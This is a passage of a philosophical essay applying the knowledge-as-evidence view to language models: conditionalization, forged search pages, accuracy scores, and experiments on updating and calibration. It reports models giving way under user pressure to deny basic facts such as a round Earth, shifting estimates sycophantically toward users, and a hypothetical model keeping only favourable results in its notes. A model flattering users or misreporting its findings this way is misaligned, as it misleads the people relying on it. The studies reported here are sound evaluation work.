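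Conditionalization can't produce this fall in probability. It sets the new probability of a proposition to its old probability conditional on what the thinker has just learned. If the old probability was 1, it is still 1 conditional on anything that had a probability above 0, so under standard conditionalization it never falls. Williamson's formula instead conditionalizes the initial probability P on E, everything the thinker knows now. The two methods agree as long as the thinker only gains knowledge, because conditionalizing on E and then on a new proposition is the same as conditionalizing on both at once. They differ when E loses a proposition through defeat or forgetting.

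A traditional Bayesian can account for the bag example without saying that the woman loses evidence. On this view, her evidence was only ever that one ball looked black. Her probability for a black ball starts at 0.999999 and declines smoothly as the red draws mount up. This is neater, but it treats how things looked as permanently certain. People misremember how things looked, so the Bayesian would still need some way to give up that certainty.

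E=K also leaves open when the probability of a black ball drops. If the woman loses her knowledge after ten red draws, the probability drops from 1 to 0.999, but if she loses it after 30, the drop is from 1 to 0.001. On Lasonen-Aarnio's idea of unreasonable knowledge, she might go on knowing that one ball is black because she stubbornly ignores the draws. The probability would then still be 1 after a thousand red draws, which is hard to accept as a measure of what her evidence supports.

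Recalculating from scratch describes a language model better than revising an old number does, because the model computes each answer afresh instead of keeping a credence from one message to the next. If a chat program drops the oldest messages because the conversation has become too long, the model loses anything it knew only from those messages, and its evidential probabilities can go back to what they were before it read them.

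### Pages the model can't tell apart

Evidential probabilities are hard to follow when evidence is not transparent. Suppose a model knows that nine out of ten pages its search tool returns are genuine and true, and that the tenth is a forgery that states a falsehood and looks just like the others. As in the two sessions about the bridge, the model can learn *p* from a genuine page that states it, but from a forged page it learns only that the page states *p*, which here makes *p* 90% probable.

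Accuracy gives a way to compare policies for responding to these pages. The squared error of a credence is the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, and from 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.9 in a truth has a squared error of 0.01, and the same credence in a falsehood has one of 0.81. Weighting the errors by how common each kind of page is gives the expected squared error:

| Credence in *p* | Error if genuine | Error if forged | Expected error |
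|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the page is genuine, 0.9 if it is forged | 0 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 for every page | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1 for every page | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The policy with the smallest error matches the model's evidential probabilities, but the model can't follow it because it has to treat both kinds of page alike. If it tries to be certain only when the page is genuine, but takes every page to be genuine, it will always be certain and have the largest error of the three. Among policies that treat every page alike, assigning a probability of 0.9 has the smallest expected error.

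The example assumes that a genuine page gives the model knowledge even though it knows that one page in ten is forged. Many people would deny this. If the model did know *p*, its evidence would also entail that the page was genuine, since forged pages state only falsehoods, and it seems wrong that reading a page could settle that. If no page gives the model knowledge of *p*, its evidence is the same whether the page is genuine or forged, and supports a credence of 0.9 either way. It is more plausible that the model knows *p* when forgeries are very rare, but then the choice of policy matters less. If one page in 10,000 is forged, always being certain has an expected error only about 0.00000001 greater than always having a credence of 0.9999.

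### The dispute over conditionalization

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) gave a strong argument for conditionalization based on accuracy. They proved that a thinker who is about to learn something should expect conditionalization to make her credences more accurate than any other way of responding to what she learns. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) points out that the proof assumes that the thinker is certain she will learn only truths, and that the propositions she might learn exclude one another and cover all the possibilities.

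Ordinary learning often breaks the requirement that the propositions one might learn exclude one another. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also rain there without her learning it. Saying that she learns only what the radio reports doesn't help, since she might hear only static. Saying that she learns only what she experiences doesn't obviously help either, because a reporter could have a British accent that she doesn't notice. The forged and genuine pages also break the requirement, because what the model learns from a forgery, that the page states *p*, is also true when the page is genuine.

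Schoenfield proves that in such cases the most accurate response to learning something is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned it. If the page is genuine, the model learns *p* and should be certain of it. If the model learns only that the page states *p*, which happens only with forgeries, it should conclude that the page is forged and give *p* a credence of 0. Its expected squared error would then be 0, compared with 0.081 if it matched the evidential probabilities.

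This success depends on the model being able to tell what it has and hasn't learned, which it can't do. Schoenfield's result implies that if the rational way to update is always the one with the greatest expected accuracy, then whoever learns something should be certain of having learned it. People who think that evidence is not transparent will find that unattractive. She thinks their best response is to deny that the rational way to update always has the greatest expected accuracy.

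Aaron Bronfman suggested restricting the comparison instead to procedures that the thinker can competently carry out. In the example with the pages, this leaves a credence of 0.9 for both kinds, just as if the model's only evidence were what the page states. Schoenfield objects that thinkers can be wrong about their abilities. A parent might reasonably expect to be certain, whatever happens, that her child is the best player on the team. If the restriction depends on what she expects to be able to do, she ought to be certain that her child is the best even if she later finds that she can judge the child fairly and that the child is mediocre. Schoenfield adds that this approach would produce a messy rule that differs for each thinker, rather than ordinary conditionalization.

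Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, defends transparency, the principle that people's evidence includes facts about what their evidence does and does not include. He argues that a person can't deliberately set up an inquiry so that it is likely to favour what she wants to believe, and that this supports transparency. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, explains the argument with an example. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under one of three cups. If you are popular, it goes under the middle cup. If not, the friend tosses a coin to choose between the left and right cups. The friend then lifts an empty cup, but never the middle one.

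If all you learn is that the ball is not under the left cup, conditionalizing raises your credence that it is under the middle cup from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if all you learn is that it is not under the right cup. Either way you become more confident that you are popular, and you knew beforehand that you would. Repeating the procedure raises your credence to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

This reasoning is obviously mistaken. Normally you would also know that your friend chose to show you the left cup. Your friend would certainly do that if the ball were under the right cup, but only half the time if it were under the middle one. Once you take this into account, the probability that the ball is under the middle cup stays at 1/3. You can deceive yourself this way only if you can learn that a cup is empty without learning that you have learned it, which is possible if evidence is not transparent.

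A language model could deceive itself in a similar way during a long task. Suppose it investigates whether a drug works, records only the favourable results in its notes, and later has only those notes to rely on. The notes will make the drug look good whatever the model found, unless the model also knows how it chose what to write down.

Salow concludes from the cups that evidence is transparent. Gallow concludes instead that people whose evidence is not transparent shouldn't conditionalize. His alternative rule allows for the chance that a thinker will respond as if she had learned something other than what she did learn. On this rule, a model that will treat a forgery as though it had learned *p* should respond to apparently learning *p* with a credence of 0.9 in *p*, since one in ten of those occasions will be a mistake. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow takes the middle position that people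 sometimes lack access to their evidence but can't rationally suspect that they currently lack it. That may suit a person going about her day, but it is harder to apply to a model whose instructions warn it about forged pages.

### Updating without evidence

The participants in this dispute ask how a thinker should respond to what she might learn. Isaacs and Russell (2022) drop that starting point in *Updating Without Evidence*. Schwarz explains in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence* that the standard picture assumes a thinker is perfectly sensitive to some aspect of the world, so that she accepts a proposition about it if and only if it is true, but real thinkers don't have this perfect sensitivity.

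Isaacs and Russell distinguish between following a rule and planning to follow it. The most accurate rule is to be certain of every truth and reject every falsehood, but planning to follow it is a bad idea, because you would end up certain of many falsehoods. They propose to judge a plan by how accurate you can expect to be if you adopt it, taking into account the mistakes you might make in following it. Any plan is available to you, including plans that don't respond to your evidence.

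Sometimes this gives the familiar answer that one should conditionalize on a proposition. In Williamson's example of a clock with an unmarked dial, suppose that the pointer has 12 positions, and that someone who glances at it is equally likely to pick the right position, the one before it or the one after it. Her best plan is to divide her credence evenly among the position she picks and the two next to it. This is the same as conditionalizing on the proposition that the pointer is at one of those three positions, so that proposition serves as her evidence. Isaacs and Russell derived this from the mistakes she tends to make, rather than assuming that the proposition was her evidence.

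In another of their examples, you are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger who looks similar. You always recognise your friend, but you mistake the stranger for your friend half the time. On an account like Williamson's, you know it is your friend when it is, and otherwise your evidence leaves both possibilities open. So you might plan to be certain it is your friend when you see your friend, and to stay at 1/2 when you see the stranger. But if you try to follow this plan, you will also be certain in half of the cases in which you see the stranger, and your expected squared error will be about 0.31.

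The best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that the person is your friend when they seem to be, and 0 when they seem to be a stranger. The 2/3 reflects that the person seems to be your friend twice as often when it is your friend as when it is the stranger. The expected error is then about 0.17. The credence of 2/3 doesn't come from conditionalizing on any proposition about who came in. The plan also recommends less certainty in the case where, on Williamson's view, you know more.

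The same reasoning applies to a model that can sometimes spot a forgery. Suppose it takes every genuine page to be genuine and recognizes half of the forgeries. Of 100 pages, 95 will seem genuine to it, and 90 of those will be genuine. Its best plan is to give *p* a credence of 90/95, or about 0.95, when the page seems genuine and 0 when it doesn't, for an expected squared error of about 0.047. If it instead tried to match its evidential probabilities, which are 1 for genuine pages and 0.9 for forged ones, its expected error would be about 0.0905. That is slightly worse than if it gave *p* a credence of 0.9 every time.

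Isaacs and Russell prove that a set of mutually exclusive propositions plays the traditional role of evidence only under two conditions. The thinker must never mistake a case where one of the propositions is true for a case where another is, and nothing else about the situation can affect what she does. They think these conditions rarely hold.

Sometimes the best plan also depends on how one measures accuracy. Isaacs and Russell imagine someone whose only sustainable credences about whether his brother will get into a music school are 0, 0.5 and 1. If his evidence makes admission 90% likely, a credence of 1 is better by squared error, with an expected error of 0.1 compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so by that measure 0.5 is better. A developer whose model could express only a few levels of confidence would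 also have to choose between such measures, and the goal of accuracy alone would not settle which to use.

Isaacs and Russell compare the problem of updating to designing a robot with limited parts. The comparison suits language models because developers choose how to train them. It also shows how someone could accept E=K and still use this method. On Williamson's view, a model that knows *p* from a genuine page has evidence that makes *p* certain, so a credence of 0.95 is lower than its evidence supports. A developer can agree and still train the model to stop at 0.95, because no training would make it certain only when it knows.

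Developers who do this rely on their own evidence. To arrive at 0.95, they need to know how many pages are forged and how often the model detects the forgeries. If they have guessed these figures, the plan may be the best one by their estimates and still make the model less accurate.

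## What experiments on updating take the evidence to be

A developer who trains a model to stop at 95% has decided how much a page should change the model's confidence. Researchers who test updating make the same kind of decision when they compare a model's change in confidence with the change it should have made. The change they treat as correct depends on what they count as evidence, which they rarely state as a proposition. More often they put some text in the context, call it evidence, and work out the right response to it, even if the model's evidence would be something else under E=K.

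### Examples in the prompt as evidence

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. According to the short history in Li and colleagues' study of coin tosses, Xie and colleagues explained it in 2022 as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the examples are evidence about what kind of text the model is dealing with, and its next words reflect what it has inferred. Others tested the idea by comparing a model's prediction of the next outcome in a series with a Bayesian observer's. In 2025, for instance, Gupta and colleagues found that models gave earlier coin tosses less weight than later ones, although their order is irrelevant if the coin's bias is fixed.

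In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences say only that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first but became more coherent as the models continued training on text they had written. The models' other beliefs then changed in response to new evidence roughly as conditionalization requires. The evidence was a sentence about objects that exist only as names, so there was nothing for the models to know about them. A system can conditionalize properly on a sentence whether or not the sentence expresses something the system knows.

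### A record of tosses and a count of heads

Li and colleagues distinguish a belief's content, which is the prediction it yields now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is equivalent to. Suppose someone starts out regarding every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, she should give heads on the next toss a probability of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This probability is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, it rises to 0.6 in the first case and only to about 0.51 in the second.

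In their main experiment, the researchers told a model that a coin had an unknown fixed probability of heads, then gave it either the record, which lists every toss, or the summary, which gives only the counts. They then added 16 new tosses, a quarter or three quarters of them heads, and measured how much influence the old proportion kept. An ideal observer who had seen 64 tosses would give the old proportion four times as much influence as the new one, since 64 is four times 16. If a model that has seen 64 tosses gives the two proportions equal influence, it is updating as if it had seen only 16.

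The researchers asked for the estimate in two ways: as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, or as the probability that the next toss is heads. An ideal observer gives the same answer to both. These are some of the weights they found for 64 tosses:

| Model | Record, asked about 100 tosses | Summary, asked about 100 tosses | Record, asked about the next toss | Summary, asked about the next toss |
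|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The table includes the extremes for all nine open models, which had between 8 and 397 billion parameters. The largest came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when a model gave the same estimate from a record and from a summary, its estimates usually differed after the same 16 tosses. Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no tally of the evidence behind an answer and instead estimate its weight again each time they reread the text.

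Three of the models, with 27 to 32 billion weights, counted the heads in a 64-toss record correctly only 5% to 13% of the time. So they usually didn't know the count, although it followed from the record. By E=K, the record and the summary give such a model different evidence. It can learn from the record that the twelfth toss was heads, and from the summary that 30 tosses were heads.

This difference does not justify the unequal weights. If a model knows every toss, the correct count has probability 1 on its evidence even before it counts, and the order of the tosses doesn't affect the estimate. For such a model, the record and the summary support the same estimate with the same weight, so E=K agrees with the researchers' benchmark.

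If a model doesn't know the individual tosses in a record, it could be right to give the record less weight. A reader who glances at the record might be able to tell only that it contains about 32 heads, with a typical error of five either way. For her, the record is worth roughly 25 tosses, which is within the range of the models' results. But another experiment suggests that the models had better access to the individual tosses than she does. When asked to simulate 16 new tosses, Qwen3-8B copied the first 16 outcomes of the record in 217 of 240 attempts. Copying doesn't prove understanding, and it covers only the start of the record, but the most likely explanation is still that these models often know the tosses and fail to use what follows from them.

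A poor grasp of the record also can't explain why Qwen3.5-397B gives a stated count of 64 tosses the weight of 9 tosses when answering one question and 25 when answering the other. The count appears in digits both times, and neither question gives any information about the coin.

When the researchers let three models reason before answering, the models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. A record and a summary of 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 tosses. The reasoning gave the models knowledge of the count when they counted correctly, but they sometimes miscounted. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41%, where the true count gives 42%. In the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B made a difference to the answer, the answer followed the written count 179 times. In those 179 cases, the answer followed a count that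 was false and so was not evidence, although the true count still followed from the record.

Some current commercial models do much better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the record and the summary a weight between 58 and 66, though Opus 5.5 always has some reasoning switched on. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 and the summary 39 to 49.

The researchers also planted an estimate about the coin in some models by altering numbers inside the network, without adding any text. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new tosses largely removed the planted estimate, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the planted estimate survived the new tosses about as well as one based on a real record. Altering the numbers gave the models no new knowledge about the coin, so by E=K the two smaller models were right to give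 up the estimate so easily.

A program produced the letters and nobody tossed a coin, so strictly speaking no model could know that a coin had landed heads. This does little harm in an obvious exercise, because one can still ask what a person who knew the tosses would conclude. The problem matters more when the text looks like a report about the world.

### True, conflicting and irrelevant passages

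Kim and colleagues tested three principles. Evidence that supports an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against the answer should lower confidence, and irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, and altered the passages that accompanied them. The table has GPT-3.5-turbo's results on the science questions, with what E=K would count as evidence in each case:

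| Passage | Average stated confidence | Share correct | What the model can learn from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | Nothing |
| A true passage that supports the answer | 94% | 84% | What the passage says |
| The passage with its sentences changed to conflict with the original | 83% | 57% | That the passage says these things |
| The true passage plus contradictions of half its sentences | 95% | 85% | At most the true part, and that the passage contradicts itself |
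| A true passage that belongs to another question | 71% | 53% | What it says about the other subject |
| An explanation that reaches the right answer by luck, such as a guess | 84% | 85% | That someone guessed this answer |

On the first row with a passage, the researchers' standard and E=K both imply that the model should become more confident. They differ on the conflicting passages, where only GPT-4o lowered its confidence as the researchers wanted. But GPT-4o had answered 94% of the trivia questions correctly without help, so it probably knew most of the answers. By E=K, its confidence should not have fallen at all unless a false passage defeated that knowledge. With the passages, its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped to 86%. On the mathematics problems, it had been right only 24% of the time with an average confidence of 92%, so almost any reduction was an improvement. Averaging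 over all questions obscures this difference, but a researcher could separate the cases by first checking which answers the model gives reliably on its own.

GPT-3.5-turbo was as confident after reading passages that contradicted themselves as after reading true ones. That confidence was reasonable if the model could tell which sentences were true, perhaps because it remembered the subject, but not otherwise. The researchers' explanation is that models can filter the context using what they learned in training.

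The lucky guesses are harder to judge, because all they add to the model's evidence is that someone made them. How much that should raise its confidence depends on how often such guesses are right. They were always right in this experiment, but the model had no way to know that. GPT-3.5-turbo adopted enough of the guesses to raise its accuracy by 18 percentage points, while its stated confidence stayed about the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle unreliable evidence badly, based partly on slight rises in the other two measures of confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers.

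The researchers hold that a passage about another subject should make little difference, and E=K implies the same. The passage's inclusion might suggest that whoever supplied it thought it relevant, and so that the model had misread the question, but that would hardly justify a fall of 14 points. Accuracy fell by the same amount, so the passage probably interfered with recall.

In a further test, every passage contained the right answer, but some cited a reputable source or a controlled experiment and others cited an anonymous post or a casual observation. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence looked stronger. A language model wrote the passages, so the sources and experiments they cited may not have existed. The models' higher confidence was still reasonable if passages that cite reputable sources or controlled experiments are usually right.

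### Pressing a model to give up basic facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five truths: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models always rejected the false claim at first. The researchers then pressured them without offering any specific evidence against the truth.

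Some of the pressure was personal, such as asking the model to trust the user as a friend. Some was philosophical, such as arguing that the model merely repeats training data it can't check, and so can't be sure of anything. If a model conceded part of this, the user exploited the concession or accused the model of evading the point.

Every model gave way at least once. The older ones often yielded to appeals to friendship, while some of the newer ones resisted until the user had worked through the philosophical arguments and criticised the models' way of arguing. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these truths as fixed points for organising other beliefs. They recorded whether a model gave way in any of five attempts, so the results don't measure how often models give way. They also counted a model as giving way if it merely suspended judgement, which is a much smaller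 retreat than saying that the Earth is flat.

When a model gives way under pressure, the pressure may have defeated its knowledge or may only have changed its answer. An appeal to friendship can hardly defeat knowledge, since it contains almost no information against the claim or its source. A model would be wrong if its training data were wrong, but pointing this out gives it no reason to think the data is wrong, just as telling a geography student that she would be wrong about Spain if every atlas were wrong gives her no reason to doubt the atlases.

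The user also claimed that the training data was mostly bad. That claim could defeat knowledge if it came from someone with inside information. A developer who truthfully told a model that it had been trained on false documents about ovens would give it a reason to doubt what it had learned about baking temperatures. An anonymous user who says that everything the model learned is unreliable gives it much less reason for doubt, because so much of what the model knows fits together.

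A model might instead lose knowledge without any defeat. If knowledge requires belief, badgering a thinker until she stops believing something also stops her from knowing it, even if it gives her no good reason to doubt it. She then has less evidence. But a model that stopped accepting that the Earth is round would still know about time zones, satellite photographs and round-the-world flights, which make a round Earth overwhelmingly probable. And 2 + 2 = 4 has probability 1 on any evidence, so a model that stopped accepting either claim would be going against the evidence it had left.

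The remaining possibility is that the model knew the truth throughout and said something else. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, which sounds more like joining in a story than changing its mind. The prompts told models not to answer hypothetically, and the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model may have been playing along without saying so. One could check by asking, later in the same conversation, where the Spanish parliament meets or how long a flight from Sydney to Santiago takes. If the answers still rely on the truth, the pressure probably changed what the model said without changing what it knew.

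### Long conversations and accumulated findings

A model can also change its position gradually. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. After reading long texts on politics, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 searched the web for its own material, it changed only 1.7% of its answers.

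The researchers treat such shifts as a risk to reliability and don't say how far the models should have moved. To judge that under E=K, they would need to look at what the models learned from the texts. Someone who reads a careful book on development economics may learn facts that give her good reason to change her mind about a policy. The shifts in the debates are more suspicious. GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7% of the time when the other model tried to persuade it with information, and 65.7% of the time when it appealed to empathy. If new facts had been the main cause, the gap would probably be larger. Moral questions add a difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know moral truths. We can still use E=K to assess how a model handles the facts relevant to a moral question without settling that dispute.

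A model should sometimes change in response to earlier text. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, studied a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests each by running a program. The system looks for findings that surprise a language model, and it measures surprise by how much a result changes the model's confidence in the hypothesis. In the original design, the model gave its starting confidence without seeing any earlier findings, so a result could count as surprising even if those findings had already made it likely.

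When the researchers first put the 25 most similar earlier findings into the context, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. This applies the requirement of total evidence. Including all the earlier findings worked slightly less well, perhaps because the model took in less of the longer text. A false finding is not evidence, so one produced by a mistake in a program could wrongly make a surprising result seem expected.

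### Users' opinions

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try, as Shapira and colleagues do, to tell flattery of a user from a reasonable response to the user's opinion. They ask a model how likely an outcome is given some information, then ask again after adding that someone else expects the outcome, and again after adding that the user expects it. If the user's opinion changes the model's estimate more than the other person's does, they count the difference as sycophancy.

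They also compare the model with itself. Suppose it says that a negotiation has a 60% chance of success, that a friendly opening would occur in 80% of successful negotiations, and that it would occur in 40% of failed ones. After a friendly opening, the probability of success should be

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

If the model says 90%, its answers are inconsistent, and researchers can establish this without knowing how the negotiation ended. The models showed sycophantic shifts, which usually increased the error in models that already moved too far in response to evidence and could reduce it in models that moved too little.

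Much of the added information was invented, such as a possible turn in a conversation. This is compatible with E=K, because one can ask how probable something would be given a proposition that nobody knows. However, a model's answers can be consistent with each other without fitting the evidence. For example, a model that knew the negotiators had already walked out should not have started from 60%, and the test would not detect this mistake.

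The comparison between the user and another person assumes that both are equally well informed. If the user took part in the negotiation, a larger shift towards the user's opinion is reasonable. Atwell and colleagues also train models to stay close to the calculated figure whatever opinion the user expresses. In the example, such a model should stay at 75% even if the user says that the negotiation will succeed. This gives the opinion no weight, although the researchers begin by saying that a rational agent should count it as evidence.

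### Predictable changes of mind

If you expect to be 80% confident of something tomorrow, you should arguably be 80% confident now. Your confidence can still go up or down, but its possible future levels, weighted by their probability, should average out to your present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Someone who is 70% confident meets the requirement if she is equally likely to end up at 90% or 50%, but not if she is equally likely to end up at 90% or 70%, because those average 80%.

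*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this to look for entrenchment, the tendency to move further in the direction one already favours. It treats the model's position at the beginning of its output as the old belief and its position at the end, after reasoning or reading outside evidence, as the new one. If the old belief predicts the direction of the change, the model has departed from the Bayesian ideal. With this method, researchers don't need to know the right answer or decide how strong any piece of evidence is.

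But a predictable change doesn't show whether the earlier or the later belief was wrong. Suppose a model's average confidence on a large set of questions rises from 70% to 80% after it reads reliable sources. If it is right about 80% of them, its only mistake may have been starting too low. A model can also gain knowledge by reasoning, as the models that counted the tosses did, so its evidence can change even when it reads no new text.

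E=K raises a more basic problem. The model in the earlier example knows that nine pages out of ten are genuine. Before it reads a page that states *p*, *p* is 90% probable. Afterwards, the evidential probability of *p* is 1 if the page is genuine and 0.9 if it is forged, which averages 0.99. Confidence that matched the evidence would therefore rise predictably and fail the test. Someone who thinks evidence is transparent will see this as an objection to E=K. A defender of E=K has to say that predictable changes are not always irrational, or deny that the genuine pages give knowledge when forgeries are so common.

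*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale idea to a case where this problem is less serious. It examines a series of answers from one model and treats only those answers as new information. A model's own answers normally give it no information about the world, so its predictions should not drift steadily in one direction as the answers accumulate.

### Stating what the evidence is

The bridge example brings out how much depends on the choice. Suppose the model does not know when the bridge reopened, and a wrong page moves its confidence in 2021 from 20% to 83%. With the figures used earlier for how reliable such pages are, the verdicts are:

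| What the researcher counts as the evidence | Confidence in 2021 it supports | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened in 2021 | 100% | It moved too little |
| The page gives 2021 | 83% | It moved the right amount |
| The whole prompt, in which a trustworthy user also mentions driving across the reopened bridge in 2020 | Close to 0% | It moved in the wrong direction |

If the model had known the true date and the page had not defeated that knowledge, the right figure would be 0% even without the user's remark. A researcher can avoid hiding such a choice inside a result by taking these steps:

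1. Write the evidence as a full sentence, such as "the page gives 2021", and not just as "the page".
2. Check whether the sentence is true. If the researchers made it up, use the fallback proposition, or tell the model that the exercise is hypothetical.
3. Check that the model took it in, for instance by asking a separate copy of the model what the page says.
4. Ask the question without the page, in several wordings, to find out what the model may already know.
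5. State how reliable the source is and what the model could know about that.
6. Work out the right response under the other plausible choices of evidence, and report whether the verdict stays the same.

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing between accounts of a model's evidence by changing something that carries no information on any of them. Li and colleagues asked for the same estimate in two ways, and Kumaran and colleagues hid or displayed a model's own first answer. If the model's confidence changes as a result, something has gone wrong, whether its evidence is the prompt, the fallback proposition or only what it knows.

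## Calibration: matching frequencies and matching the evidence

Researchers can assess a model's confidence without deciding what its evidence is, by checking how often the model is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this standard to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. A calibrated language model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

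The most common measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. For each bin, she takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. She then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

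calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The measured calibration error can depend on how wide the bins are. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 60% are right, and 50 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 90% are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the calibration error is 0.3. With a single bin, it is 0, because average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

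The formula uses the model's confidence and the truth of its answers, but not what the model had read or retained, or why it was confident. Confidence can therefore be calibrated without responding to evidence. A forecaster who says 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, though her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it gives its right and wrong answers the same score.

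### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer. It gets 80 right, so its calibration error is 0. It knows 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40, getting 20 of those right. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.04 and each wrong one has 0.64, for an average of 0.16.

Now suppose the model gives the same answers, but has a confidence of 1 in the 60 it knows and 0.5 in the 40 guesses. Half of the guesses are right, so the calibration error is still 0. The average squared error, called the Brier score, falls to 0.10. Under E=K, whatever a thinker knows has probability 1, so this confidence also matches the model's evidence if that evidence gives each guess a probability of 0.5.

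| Confidence | Calibration error | Average squared error | Does it match the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every answer | 0 | 0.16 | No |
| 1 in the 60 known answers, 0.5 in the 40 guesses | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1 in the 80 right answers, 0 in the 20 wrong ones | 0 | 0 | No |

Squared error separates the top two rows because a model scores better if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. But squared error doesn't measure the match with the evidence either. The bottom row has the best possible score, and a model could achieve it only by being certain, for no good reason, about guesses that happened to be right.

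Luck also affects the middle row. A model that guesses between two equally probable answers on 40 questions will often get 17 or 23 right instead of 20. With 23 right, its calibration error would be 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03, although nothing is wrong with its confidence. The effect of luck tends to shrink over thousands of questions.

### Well-supported confidence with poor calibration

Errors caused by a bad choice of questions do not average out. Suppose a model has no prior view about when any of 100 bridges reopened, and it reads one page about each. It knows that pages of this kind are right 95% of the time, and reading a single page isn't enough for it to know the date. Its evidence therefore makes each page's date 95% probable. But a researcher wrote all 100 pages with false dates. The model gives 100 wrong answers with 0.95 confidence, so its calibration error is 0.95 and its average squared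 error is about 0.90, even though its confidence in each answer matches its evidence.

If the researcher had mixed the 100 false pages with 1,900 genuine ones, the same answers with the same 95% confidence would have been part of a perfectly calibrated result, because 1,900 out of 2,000 is 95%. Calibration therefore depends on the set of questions as well as on the model. A test using only forgeries shows how the model would do if all its pages were forged, which may be useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model misjudged the pages.

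Something like this happened in experiments by Kim and colleagues, where the calibration error of GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on science questions was 0.11 with the original passages and 0.30 with passages altered to conflict with them. On trivia questions, the lucky guesses raised the share of right answers from 85% to 97%, while the model's average stated confidence stayed at 82% or 83%. Its calibration error rose from 0.035 to 0.153 because it was now right more often than its stated confidence implied, though it had no way to know how reliable the guesses were.

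Developers can also improve calibration from outside the model. If a model has been right 70% of the time when it stated 90%, a program can replace every 90% with 70%. Temperature scaling, a common method of this kind, adjusts a model's probabilities to fit its results on a separate set of questions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that such methods supply something the model itself lacks. On E=K, the corrected figure rests on the developer's evidence, since the developer knows the model's record and the model may not.

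### Confidence in what a model knows

In the example of the 100 answers, a model that matched its evidence would be fully confident of the 60 answers it knows. Williamson allows that a probability of 1 on the evidence doesn't require absolute certainty, but a confidence of 0.8 is far less than the evidence supports. So why not train the model to report 1 whenever it knows the answer?

But evidence isn't transparent, and a model can't always tell what it knows from what it only seems to know. Suppose that 20 of the 40 guesses seem to the model just like the things it knows, and that 10 of these are right. If it is told to report 1 for what it knows and 0.5 for everything else, it reports 1 for 80 answers, of which 70 are right. Its average squared error is (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.15, and its calibration error is 0.10. If it instead reports 0.875 for those 80 answers, its calibration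 error is 0 and its squared error falls to 0.1375. It can't do better without telling the two kinds of answer apart, but it then reports 0.875 for 60 truths that its evidence makes certain.

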